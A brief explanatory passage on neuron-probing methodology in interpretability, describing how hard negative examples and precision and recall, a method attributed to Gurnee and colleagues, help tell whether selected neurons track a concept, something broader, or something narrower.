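Neurons for related concepts pass most of the statistical checks because they do predict the label on the dataset. Harder negative examples, which contain the related concepts without the concept itself, address this problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using precision and recall to help identify what the dataset is missing. High recall with low precision suggests that the selected neurons are polysemantic or respond to something broader than the concept. If precision is high but recall is low, the neurons may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than all French text. The researcher can then add examples that separate the two possibilities and rerun the selection to see whether it returns the same neurons.
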